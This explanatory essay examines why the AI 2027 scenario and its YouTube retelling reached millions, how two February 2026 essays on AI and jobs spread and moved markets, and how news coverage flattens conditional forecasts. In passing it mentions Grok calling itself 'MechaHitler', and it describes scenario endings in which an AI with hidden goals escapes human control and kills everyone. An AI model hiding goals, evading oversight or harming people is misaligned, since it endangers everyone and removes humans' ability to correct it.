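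In the summer of 2025, a video brought the scenario to a much larger audience. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems, had started a YouTube channel called AI in Context, hosted by the former actor Aric Floyd. Its first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, retells AI 2027 in about 35 minutes, with cinematic lighting and an interview with Kokotajlo.

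Chana Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, gave an unusually open account of how the channel's first video performed. The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 the video had 8.9 million, roughly 180 to 590 times as many. (Her table gives the date as December 2024, an obvious slip, since the channel didn't exist then.) She published the same kinds of figures for the second video, about the day Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler".

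| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average minutes per view (hours ÷ views) | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Views arriving from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
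| Cost per view | 1.8 cents | 6.4 cents |

The 9.4 minutes comes from dividing 84 million minutes (1.4 million hours) by 8.9 million views. This roughly agrees with the reported 29%, since the soundtrack ran for just under 35 minutes when 80,000 Hours replayed it on its own podcast, and 29% of that is about 10 minutes. The second video's figures are less consistent. A commenter on Messinger's post put its average at about 13.5 minutes per view, but the watch hours imply only 9.3, so it is unclear whether viewers watched it for longer than the first.

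At most 2.4 million of the video's 8.9 million views can have been complete, and only if everyone else left immediately. People still spent far more time on the video than on the website at launch. A million early visitors would have had to spend 84 minutes each on the site to match the video's 1.4 million hours of viewing. The website kept attracting readers after launch, so the difference over the whole year must have been smaller.

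Other people's videos about AI 2027 also did well. Messinger described the BBC World Service's *AI2027: Is this how AI might destroy humanity?* as unusually successful for the BBC. She also said that a video by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan was 8.1 times as successful as Yoganathan's average.

Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* on 10 March that the AI 2027 video had recently passed 10 million views and the MechaHitler video 3 million. Both totals predate YouTube's August 2026 change to how it defines a view, so the new rules didn't inflate them. AI 2040, a successor by the same authors, calls for spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

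### Why this scenario?

People usually give four explanations for the success of AI 2027: it is a story, its authors promoted it well, the authors had impressive credentials, and it came out at the right moment. All four are plausible, and the evidence on each is different.

The viewing figures give only weak support to Messinger's view that the video did well partly because it tells a story, which makes people want to keep watching. People watched on average 29% of the AI 2027 video. Two earlier, more conventional 80,000 Hours videos averaged 23.3%, for one on the risks from AI, and 34.8%, for one on the risks from biological weapons. The videos differ in length and audience, and a video that reaches millions of strangers will probably lose more of them than one that reaches existing fans. Still, if the plot had a powerful hold on viewers, the figure for AI 2027 would probably be higher.

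The story form may matter more for getting people to start reading. A story is easy to describe to a friend, and a journalist can open an article with it, as the New York Times did. But the form clearly isn't enough to reach a wide audience. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also described dated events year by year, and it became known mainly to people who already followed AI closely. AI Futures Project names three other scenarios good enough to have won its $2,500 prize: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. All three existed when AI 2027 came out but are far less famous, even though at least the last has an equally frightening premise.

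Promotion can explain much of the first wave of attention. AI 2027 had a newspaper column, a popular blog and a major podcast lined up for its launch, and dozens of reviewers who were ready to talk about it. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, a blog post, had no comparable promotion. This fits research on diffusion, which found that the largest hits spread more through big broadcasts than through long chains of sharing.

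It explains less of the second wave. 80,000 Hours advertised its video in a newsletter with about 500,000 subscribers, but only 4% of views, or about 360,000, came from outside YouTube, including newsletters, group chats and other social media. Most of the rest must have come from people who found the video on YouTube, largely through its recommendations.

Promotion may still have started the recommendations, because ranked feeds respond to early reactions. The 4% also leaves out an important kind of promotion, other YouTubers' videos and posts, because the viewers they sent were already on YouTube. Messinger noticed that the click-through rate rose over time and took this as a sign that the people YouTube found liked the video more than the first viewers, many of whom had come from the newsletter. She may be right, but the team was also testing new titles and thumbnails at the same time,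 and she called that testing crucial. A better thumbnail would raise the click-through rate even if the new viewers were no keener than the first ones.

Almost everything that promoted AI 2027 prominently featured its authors' credentials. Alexander began his announcement by claiming that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions had all come true, then immediately qualified the claim. For instance, Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that, in Alexander's view, never came. Still, an old forecast that had mostly held up gave readers who had never heard of Kokotajlo a reason to take a strange new one seriously. His break with OpenAI had also already made him newsworthy.

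80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, the newsletter item that advertised the video, relied on the same kinds of credentials. It cited the 2021 predictions and Lifland's standing among the world's top forecasters, and mentioned that Vice President JD Vance says he has read the report. Some of the credentials it cited, such as Kokotajlo's interview with Douthat, existed only because AI 2027 had already attracted attention.

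Credentials probably matter most to people who decide what others will see. An editor or podcast host has to justify giving an hour to a story about human extinction, and a former OpenAI researcher with a good record makes that much easier. People choosing a video on YouTube usually don't know who wrote the report behind it, and the title of the 80,000 Hours video mentions neither the authors nor AI 2027. Credentials therefore explain the podcasts and newspaper interviews better than they explain the video's 8.9 million views.

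AI 2027 came out at a favourable time. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AI with human-level general abilities within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out at the start of the scenario, and hundreds of millions of people had tried a chatbot. Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had sounded like science fiction in 2021, two years before most people had spoken to a chatbot. Timing may explain why no such scenario reached a mass audience then, but it can't explain why AI 2027 did so much better than the other scenarios available in the spring of 2025.

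Interest in the video also lasted longer than a burst of news interest would have. The video came out about three months after the scenario and was still gaining views in early 2026. Messinger reported that on most days it got more views than the newer MechaHitler video.

### What a second video can show

The MechaHitler video offers a rough check on these explanations because it had the same channel, presenter and director as the AI 2027 video, and a similar budget and dramatic style. It also had some advantages, as the channel now had many subscribers and Hank Green, one of the best-known science communicators on YouTube, urged his followers to watch the video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. Messinger saw no noticeable effect on views from Green's appeal, though she thought it may have brought subscribers.

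The second video got 30% as many views as the first. It had been out about three months less, but that probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because by December views of both had fallen to a small fraction of their peak. High production values and a charming presenter therefore seem to be enough for a few million views on this channel, but not for nine million. The rest must have come from something about AI 2027 itself or from being the first video on a new channel.

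The click-through rates narrow this down a little. For videos that people find in a feed,

views = number of times shown × click-through rate

The second video had a higher click-through rate but far fewer views, so YouTube must have shown it much less often, probably under a third as many times. YouTube's software may have predicted that the MechaHitler story would appeal to fewer people. Narrow appeal can even raise a video's click-through rate, because if it is shown mainly to people who already like the channel, they are more likely to click on it than the general public would be.

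The two videos differ in at least five ways, so comparing them can't show which feature of AI 2027 mattered. The AI 2027 video is about a possible future and ends with a threat to everyone alive, while the MechaHitler video is about something that had already happened and, in Messinger's words, "trails off" somewhat. The MechaHitler video was about Musk, who is politically divisive, and its commenters split over whether it was too soft or too hard on him. Messinger thinks it was also less shareable and less novel, but calls these guesses.

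It provides even less evidence about the story form, because both videos tell stories. The videos also cannot explain the success of the original text, because it had drawn almost a million visitors before the channel released anything about it.

The BBC's and Yoganathan's results are better evidence that the subject itself was a large part of the appeal, because different people made those videos for different audiences. But Messinger, who calls the topic "probably a major factor", picked these examples because they had done well, and there may be other videos about AI 2027 that hardly anyone watched. The topic also includes the scenario's name as well as its plot. By the summer of 2025, people had heard of AI 2027, partly because of its launch, so some of the video's success may be a delayed result of the promotion in April.

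### What the channel doesn't know about its viewers

Viewers seemed to like the AI 2027 video. It received 35,000 comments and about 363,000 likes, which made up 97.3% of its ratings. Critical commenters called it speculative or alarmist, objected to its framing of the United States against China, or argued that language models merely predict text and will never become superintelligent. Matt Reardon, who wrote a separate critique, complained that the video didn't really make an argument.

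The views and likes don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Likes amount to about 4% of views, and people can like a video without being persuaded by it. Messinger wrote that the team has no good data on who is watching or whether watching changes their behaviour. The team wants viewers to act on what they have learned but isn't sure what they should do.

She considers it reasonable to value an hour of watching the video at anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour of reading the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are less likely than the website's readers to be the audience the organisation wants, and they probably engage less deeply, but most of them would never have found the organisation otherwise. The video's 1.4 million viewing hours would then be worth between 4,700 and 470,000 hours of reading, at a cost of between 33 cents and $33 per reading hour. She thinks even the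 higher figure is comparable to other programmes the organisation considers worthwhile.

In the comments, a reader who works on animal welfare asked what the team was evaluating for. She said her field has made many documentaries, and that people recommend making more based on experience or intuition, without clear evidence that they are a cost-effective way to help animals. Messinger agreed, replying, "We don't know how much impact we're having." She hoped to have a way to measure it within the next quarter or two.

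Any such measure would also need to cover unwanted effects. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's launch announcement, a software developer from a poor country wrote that he studied every day but could never compete with an AI. He asked how he and his family could survive, and whether he should just lie down and die.

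## Two essays on AI and jobs that went viral in February 2026

AI 2027 took a team more than half a year to write. In February 2026, two pieces about AI and jobs that were written much faster each spread within days. Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, warned office workers that AI was about to transform their jobs. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a fictional memo from 2028 in which AI wrecks the American economy. Journalists soon linked the memo to a fall in share prices. If they were right, the scenario led people to move large sums of money, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a view count.

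### Shumer's warning

Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, asked readers to think back to February 2020, when only a few people were worried about a new virus. He thought AI had reached the same stage and would be much bigger than Covid. His main evidence was his own job, where he would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product that the AI had already tested. He expected lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience soon, and cited AI developers' estimates of one to five years. He argued that displaced workers would have nothing to retrain for, because AI is improving at all cognitive work at once. He advised people to pay $20 a month for a good model, practise with it for an hour a day and build up savings. He ended by asking them to share the essay.

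Fortune published a shortened version of Shumer's essay on 11 February, the day after it went viral on X. The original was about 5,000 words long and contained some evidence that others could check. According to Velikov's summary, *Something Big Is Happening* cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Shumer extended this trend to predict AI that works alone for days within a year, weeks within two years and months within three. Fortune's version kept his anecdotes but cut the passage containing this data.

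A newsletter article, *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, put the essay's views on X at over 20 million after 24 hours and 65 million after about two days. Alec, in *AIWA "The One Thing" #06*, gave 73 million for the first 48 hours and 82 million soon afterwards. These times are imprecise, but the essay seems to have gained more views on its second day than on its first, and relatively few after that. Such a short burst suggests that most of the views came from shares by a few accounts with large followings, or from X's own recommendations.

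X counts a view each time a post is displayed, so 80 million views could have come from far fewer people. Several writers still treated the figure as a count of readers. Pavón wrote in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that people had read the essay over 70 million times, and Lanos wrote in *Something Big Is Happening* that they had downloaded it more than 80 million times. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equated the views with more than a third of X's users, which would be true only if every view came from a different person.

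Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported that the essay had 53,000 likes when it had been displayed 33 million times. That is one like for every 620 displays, compared with one for every 25 views of the AI 2027 video. YouTube and X count views too differently for this to show that people liked the essay less, but it does suggest that most displays involved little attention. Still, if only 1% of 80 million displays led to a full reading, the essay was read in full 800,000 times.

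The essay has almost no plot, so storytelling can't explain its success. In *Love It If We Made It*, Siegler thought it was good mainly because people outside the industry could easily understand it, unlike a recent essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The viral essay also combined anxiety with practical advice, each of which made articles more likely to reach the most-emailed list in Berger and Milkman's newspaper data.

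Critics attacked both Shumer's reasoning and his motives. The newsletter writer accepted most of his facts but not his conclusions, arguing that software is unusually easy for AI because a program can be run and tested automatically, whereas nobody can check a legal strategy or a diagnosis that way. The writer also argued that employers don't replace people as soon as a machine can do their work, because somebody has to accept liability, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. Pavón used the same point against the Covid comparison, since AI has to go through companies' procurement departments and a virus doesn't. These objections are strongest against Shumer's dates, and they don't rule out the same changes happening more slowly.

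Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, called the essay irresponsible. They also thought Shumer contradicted himself by claiming that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future while describing a tool that lets anyone build an app. Those claims are compatible, because a few people can control a technology that many use. Their complaint about tone is harder to answer. When Shumer later said he didn't mean to scare anyone, they replied that an essay that opens with a deadly pandemic is bound to scare people. On CNBC, Shumer described his "core message" as a call for workers to start experimenting with AI, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*.

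Others called the essay a disguised advertisement, since Shumer sells AI tools. In the Fortune version he recommended ChatGPT and Claude rather than his own product, though he invited readers to follow him on X for advice about models. Some critics dismissed the essay as AI-generated. Megan McArdle of the Washington Post replied that if AI-generated text could convince so many people, those critics should expect AI to be more disruptive.

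### A memo from 2028

Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, was the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack and claimed that his portfolio had gained more than 200% since May 2023, as Fortune (2026) reported. He wrote the memo with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur who had suggested the idea. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) came out on Sunday 22 February. It opens by calling itself "a scenario, not a prediction", then switches to a memo dated 30 June 2028 that looks back on how the crisis unfolded:

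1. AI becomes good enough at coding that companies can build their own versions of software they used to rent. Software firms have to cut prices, then cut staff and spend the savings on AI.
2. Other companies do the same. One that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen, so weak sales don't slow the purchase of AI.
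3. AI agents do people's shopping. They compare every delivery app and avoid card fees, which ruins businesses that profit from customers' habits and impatience.
4. Well-paid workers lose their jobs or take worse ones. A product manager on $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. The top 10% of earners account for over half of consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3 to 4%.
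5. Companies with falling sales replace more workers with AI, and the cycle repeats.
6. Software companies default on their loans. Life insurers hold many of these loans, so the losses spread. Lenders then begin to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, because even borrowers with excellent credit may lose their incomes.

In the memo's scenario, unemployment is 10.2% by June 2028, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The fall could reach 57% if mortgages fail too. The last paragraphs return to February 2026 and say that none of these loops has begun and that parts of the scenario certainly won't happen.

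Most of the economic dispute is about the memo's claim that the cycle of layoffs has "no natural brake". If every 100 layoffs reduce spending enough to cause another 50, an initial 100 layoffs eventually lead to a total of 200. The cycle lacks a natural brake only if every 100 layoffs cause at least 100 more.

Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, argued that several things would limit the disruption, as summarised in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, then level off. Replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more computing power, which would push up its price until humans were cheaper for some tasks. And when AI lowers costs, customers pay lower prices or owners earn higher profits, and both groups can spend what they gain.

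This last objection challenges the basis of the memo's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. In those accounts, all output is somebody's income. If $100 moves from workers who would have spent $90 of it to owners who spend $40, consumption falls by $50. But total demand falls only if the owners don't invest the difference, and in the memo they invest their profits heavily in AI computing. Flight argued that Citrini's outcome requires wages to collapse and profits to go unspent, which has never happened.

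Flight also pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. This objection is weaker, because in the memo such advertisements don't fall sharply until the end of 2026, so current data can show only that the crisis hasn't started yet.

The economist Tyler Cowen and Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times were also critical, though Armstrong later discussed a historical parallel that partly supports Citrini: the "Engels' pause" in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. The episode shows that workers can miss out on the gains from new technology for a long time, but it is weak evidence that demand could collapse within two years.

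Bloch responded with *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, a scenario that copied Citrini's format and premise but ended happily. A reader who finds both stories convincing has learned little about which is more likely.

### What happened to share prices

On Monday 23 February, the first trading day after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow Jones 1.7%, or 822 points, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) said outright that the memo was "causing stocks named in the report to tank", though it also mentioned trade policy.

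The closing figures below come from *Stock Market Update*, SiliconANGLE (2026) and Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026).

| Company | Change on 23 February | Named in the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | −13.1% | No |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | −9.9% | No |
| KKR (investment firm) | −8.9% | Yes |
| Capital One | −8.8% | Yes |
| American Express | −7.2% | Yes |
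| DoorDash | −6.6% | Yes |
| Mastercard | −5.8% | Yes |
| Visa | −4.5% | Yes |

The memo does not mention the two companies with the largest falls in the table, or two other software firms, Datadog and Zscaler. Small nevertheless cited all four as examples of the damage to stocks named in the memo.

IBM's fall has an obvious alternative explanation. On the same Monday, TheStreet Pro reported, Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could do much of the work of modernising programs in COBOL. Many banking and government systems still use this decades-old programming language, often on IBM's machines. IBM's fall also had a large effect on the headline figure because the Dow is based on share prices in dollars. Its drop of $33.78 took about a third more off the index than American Express's drop of $24.94.

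There was other bad news. President Trump had said on Saturday that he would raise a temporary tariff on imports from 10% to 15%, and tension between the United States and Iran was growing. KKR and similar firms were already under pressure because Blue Owl Capital, another investment firm, had restricted withdrawals the week before.

Investors had also been selling shares over AI for weeks. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes falls in the shares of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer after an earlier Anthropic announcement. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 dropped 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before the memo, as investors sold shares in companies likely to lose out from AI. That fall was bigger than the one on 23 February and came two days after Shumer's essay went viral, so his essay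 could also have been blamed for a market drop.

The timing on the day is inconclusive. Sosnick (2026), of the brokerage Interactive Brokers, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose, although the memo had been out since Sunday. Traders may have needed time to read it or to notice that others were reacting to it, but the delay would also make sense if later news mattered.

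The pattern across industries is also mixed. The falls in payment companies' and DoorDash's shares fit the memo closely. But TheStreet Pro listed retailers among the day's safe havens, and their shares should have fallen if investors expected consumer spending to collapse. Perhaps investors accepted the memo's claim that AI would undercut particular businesses and ignored its prediction of a wider crisis.

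### What an event study can attribute

Economists usually measure the effect of news on share prices with an *event study*. They first use several months of earlier data to estimate how a share normally moves with a benchmark, such as the whole market. They then calculate how far it departed from that pattern around the event:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly the share responds to the benchmark. Suppose American Express has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. The S&P 500 fell 1.0% on 23 February, so the expected return for American Express was −1.2%. It actually fell 7.2%, so the abnormal return was −6.0%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over the chosen days and check whether the total is too large to be ordinary fluctuation.

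This removes the effect of tariffs to the extent that they moved American Express shares in their usual proportion to the market. It can't remove the effect of other news about the same company or industry. An event study shows that shares moved unusually on certain days, and researchers need other evidence to say what caused the moves.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) covers the relevant days, but the events it studies are Anthropic's disclosures, not Citrini's memo. Its sample consists of 31 companies: eight that maintain old computer systems, including IBM; 16 financial firms that may depend on such systems, including American Express and Capital One; and seven software and infrastructure firms that serve as the benchmark.

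| Average abnormal return around 24 February | 23 to 25 February | 24 and 25 February only |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that maintain old systems | −6.4% | −0.9% |
| Financial firms | −2.6% | +0.3% |

Leaving out 23 February removes nearly all of the effect, so the effect must have happened on that Monday. Gong interprets it as a response to Anthropic's news. Someone studying the memo would enter the same date and get the same numbers, and could credit Citrini instead.

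Shares in firms that maintain old systems fell furthest, which fits the COBOL announcement better than the memo. But companies that mentioned old systems more often in their official filings didn't clearly do worse than others, perhaps because the sample was small and the measure only counted keywords. Financial firms did slightly worse around 5 March, when Anthropic published a report on AI and the labour market, than they had in February, so they could evidently fall this much without a new Citrini memo. Gong calls the analysis exploratory.

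The choice of benchmark could also distort the result. One of Gong's seven benchmark companies is ServiceNow, whose fictional 18% share-price fall is an early turning point in the memo. If the memo also pushed down the benchmark, the calculation subtracts part of the memo's effect. Brattle warns of this kind of distortion in lawsuits over AI announcements, because news about one company often affects others. Researchers also have to use judgement in choosing which days to measure. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 came out on 20 January 2025 but that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January.

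A better test of the memo would compare the share prices of the companies it names, minute by minute, with those of similar companies it leaves out. But Citrini named companies because they looked vulnerable to AI, and shares in such companies may fall whenever investors worry about AI. A researcher would therefore also need to check how the same shares did on days such as 12 February.

The memo probably contributed to the falls at DoorDash and the payment companies. DoorDash is the clearest case, because the memo made it the "poster child" for its argument and neither COBOL nor Blue Owl had much to do with food delivery. The memo probably explains little of IBM's fall, and nobody can say how much it contributed to the 1% fall in the S&P 500.

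### Authors without a research institution

Neither Shumer nor van Geelen needed a university, think tank or established newspaper to publish. Their essays also took far less time than AI 2027. Van Geelen wrote that he spent 100 hours on the memo, according to Fortune (2026), while AI 2027 took more than 30 person-months, or roughly 4,800 hours. More than 100 people commented on a single draft of AI 2027, while Shumer thanked three people for reviewing his drafts and Citrini thanked one for proofreading.

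Both authors had other advantages, though. Van Geelen already had a large audience of investors and a reputation for picking winning shares, and Shumer could present himself as an insider. Well-known people and outlets then amplified both essays. Fortune made Shumer's look like a normal newspaper column, and Michael Burry, an investor famous for his bearish views, shared Citrini's memo with the comment "And you think I'm bearish", according to Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

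Publishing this way also meant that most of the scrutiny came afterwards. Chilson and Frazier's reply appeared in Fortune nine days after Shumer's essay. Lichtenberg's article on Citadel Securities' rebuttal came out three days after share prices fell, too late for anyone who had already sold because of the memo.

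## How conditional scenarios turn into flat predictions in the news

Citrini's memo opened with a disclaimer, but that helps only the people who read it, and many people meet a scenario through someone else's summary. *Headline compression* is the loss of conditions, probabilities and alternative endings when someone retells a scenario in a few words. It usually involves four steps:

1. A spread of possible dates becomes one year.
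2. One branch of the story becomes the whole story.
3. "If" becomes "will".
4. The authors become people who said it would happen.

The last step also affects how journalists cover the authors later. Once journalists have reported that someone predicted an event, any change to the forecast looks like a retraction.

### Two invented forecasts

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that AI companies automate their own research. If they do, she thinks there is a 40% chance that the resulting system has hidden goals, and if it does, a 50% chance that nobody notices in time. She therefore puts the chance of all three at 10% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). A newspaper then leaves out both the conditions and the probability when it runs the headline "AI will escape human control, expert warns".

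The expert gives this outcome a 10% chance overall. A reader who takes the automation for granted will think her estimate is 20%. One who also takes the hidden goals for granted will think it is 50%, and one who assumes the last condition as well will think she considers the outcome certain. Lack of space hardly justifies leaving out the probability, because "Expert sees 1-in-10 chance that AI escapes human control" is only two words longer than the flat prediction.

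Dates cause a different problem. Suppose another researcher gives these chances of superintelligence arriving:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of arriving by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 14% | 29% |
| 2029 | 11% | 40% |
| 2030 | 9% | 49% |
| 2031 | 7% | 56% |
| Later or never | 44%, spread thinly | – |

His *mode*, the year he thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive, is 2027. His *median* is 2031, the year in which the total probability that it has arrived passes 50%. The median is later because superintelligence can't arrive in the past but could take many decades. He can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still be 85% sure that superintelligence won't arrive then.

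Suppose 2027 passes without superintelligence and he learns nothing else. He removes 2027 and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.85 so they add up to 100% again. His mode moves to 2028. The total probability by the end of 2031 is now 48%, so his median moves to 2032, provided he had given that year at least 2%. The mode and median have each moved by one year only because time has passed. But a journalist who compares his old mode (2027) with his new median (2032) will report a five-year delay.

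### One year in the title

Something similar happened to AI 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the authors' past median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started the first draft in January 2024, but 2028 by publication. Lifland's was 2031.

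The authors did mention this at the launch. A footnote on the scenario's front page gave the longer medians, and Alexander subtitled his announcement on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". On 22 November 2025, more than seven months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the introduction that made the same point and said they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive.

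The team also wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were, as Lifland told the host, Daniel Filan, in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety. Many retellings include only the ending in which everyone dies. Filan described that ending as the one the authors considered more likely, and Lifland didn't object, so journalists had some reason to choose it.

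But that ending depends on much more than the date. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would have the particular goals it has in the story. He also thinks there is a less than 50% chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, since keeping humans alive would require little sacrifice. Many of his co-authors put that chance close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

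The American business magazine Inc left all of this out. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) begins, "Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027." This sentence combines all four steps and also gets the date wrong, because the AI in the story kills everyone in 2030. The writer may have taken the month from the scenario's publication date, April 2025.

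### The postponed apocalypse of January 2026

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model for forecasting AI progress. Within days, news sites were reporting that Kokotajlo had put off the end of the world:

- "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" (Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story)
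- "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End" (eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026))
- "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed" (translated from Hungarian, Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026))
- "AI's destruction of humanity is postponed" (translated from Bulgarian, Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*)

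The new forecast changed the estimates of when AI would be able to do certain kinds of work. The Guardian noted in its own story that the forecast didn't include a date for the destruction of humanity.

The articles were often more careful than their headlines. The Guardian's reporter wrote that 2027 was only the team's "most likely" guess and that some of them expected it to take longer. This came about 200 words in, in the sixth paragraph, further than people get in an average visit to a news page. The words "one possible ending" came six paragraphs later. In Croatia, the headline of tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* was about a man who warned of the end of the world by 2027 and then moved the deadline, but the text kept both of the Guardian's qualifications.

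Some outlets introduced new errors when they retold the story. The Guardian gave "mid-2030" as the time when the AI kills everyone in that ending. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 and the Irish site TechCentral.ie changed this to the middle of the 2030s, about five years later. The Croatian and Bulgarian sites copied the date correctly.

On 27 January the AI Futures Project replied with a list of mistakes in articles by the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror. It accused three of them of implying that the authors had been confident about 2027. The accusation seems fair to Inc but harsh on the Guardian's article, at least in the version the Irish Examiner reprinted.

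Its other two complaints are stronger. Four of the newspapers compared the old mode with a figure from the new model based on median settings. They also credited that figure to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's settings. The Project's website displayed Lifland's results by default because he was the model's first author. Lifland said on AXRP that a label beside the graphs made this clear, but that journalists assumed the figures were from his better-known colleague. The Project then made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

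Like-for-like figures show a smaller change:

| AGI forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Most likely year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |

The authors had become less confident that AGI would come soon, so the newspapers had the direction right. But Kokotajlo's median estimate had already reached 2030 by November, and the December model barely changed it. Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo also still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Someone who read only that the apocalypse had been delayed until 2034 would probably not have guessed this.

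Before the delay of about four years, Kokotajlo's median had moved about 43 years closer. The Project's list gives it as around 2070 in 2018, a rough figure that the Project inferred from an old forecast, and 2027 by the end of 2022.

Readers can also misread these forecasts by subtracting one median date from another. On AXRP, Lifland gave medians of about 2032 for an *Automated Coder* and 2035 for AGI. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The two dates are three years apart, but his median for the gap was only about 1.25 years.

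When delays can be very long, the median time for a whole project can be longer than the sum of the medians for its stages. Suppose that a project has two stages, and each takes one, two or six years, with equal and independent chances. The median for each stage is two years, which adds up to four, but the median for the whole project is seven, because there's a 5 in 9 chance that at least one stage takes six years and brings the total to seven or more.

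### When the dates moved closer

Three months after the newspapers reported the delay, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier. They had been impressed by new models, especially Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and by METR's finding that the length of coding tasks AI can do was growing faster than they had assumed.

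In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again. It also estimated that AI progress was about 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027, up from roughly 65% in April. On 30 September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that every author now expected a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

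These forecasts are about different milestones:

| Date in 2026 | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January | Automated Coder | 50% by late 2029 |
| April | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| August | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
| September | Automation of the whole AI research process | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

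Kokotajlo's September forecast for automating all of AI research was about the same as the one he had given in August for a Superhuman AI Researcher, so his testimony wasn't a revision. Someone who compared only the April and September dates would conclude that he had pushed his forecast back by six months, but the April date was for automating only the coding. Automating all of the research is harder because it also involves choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results.

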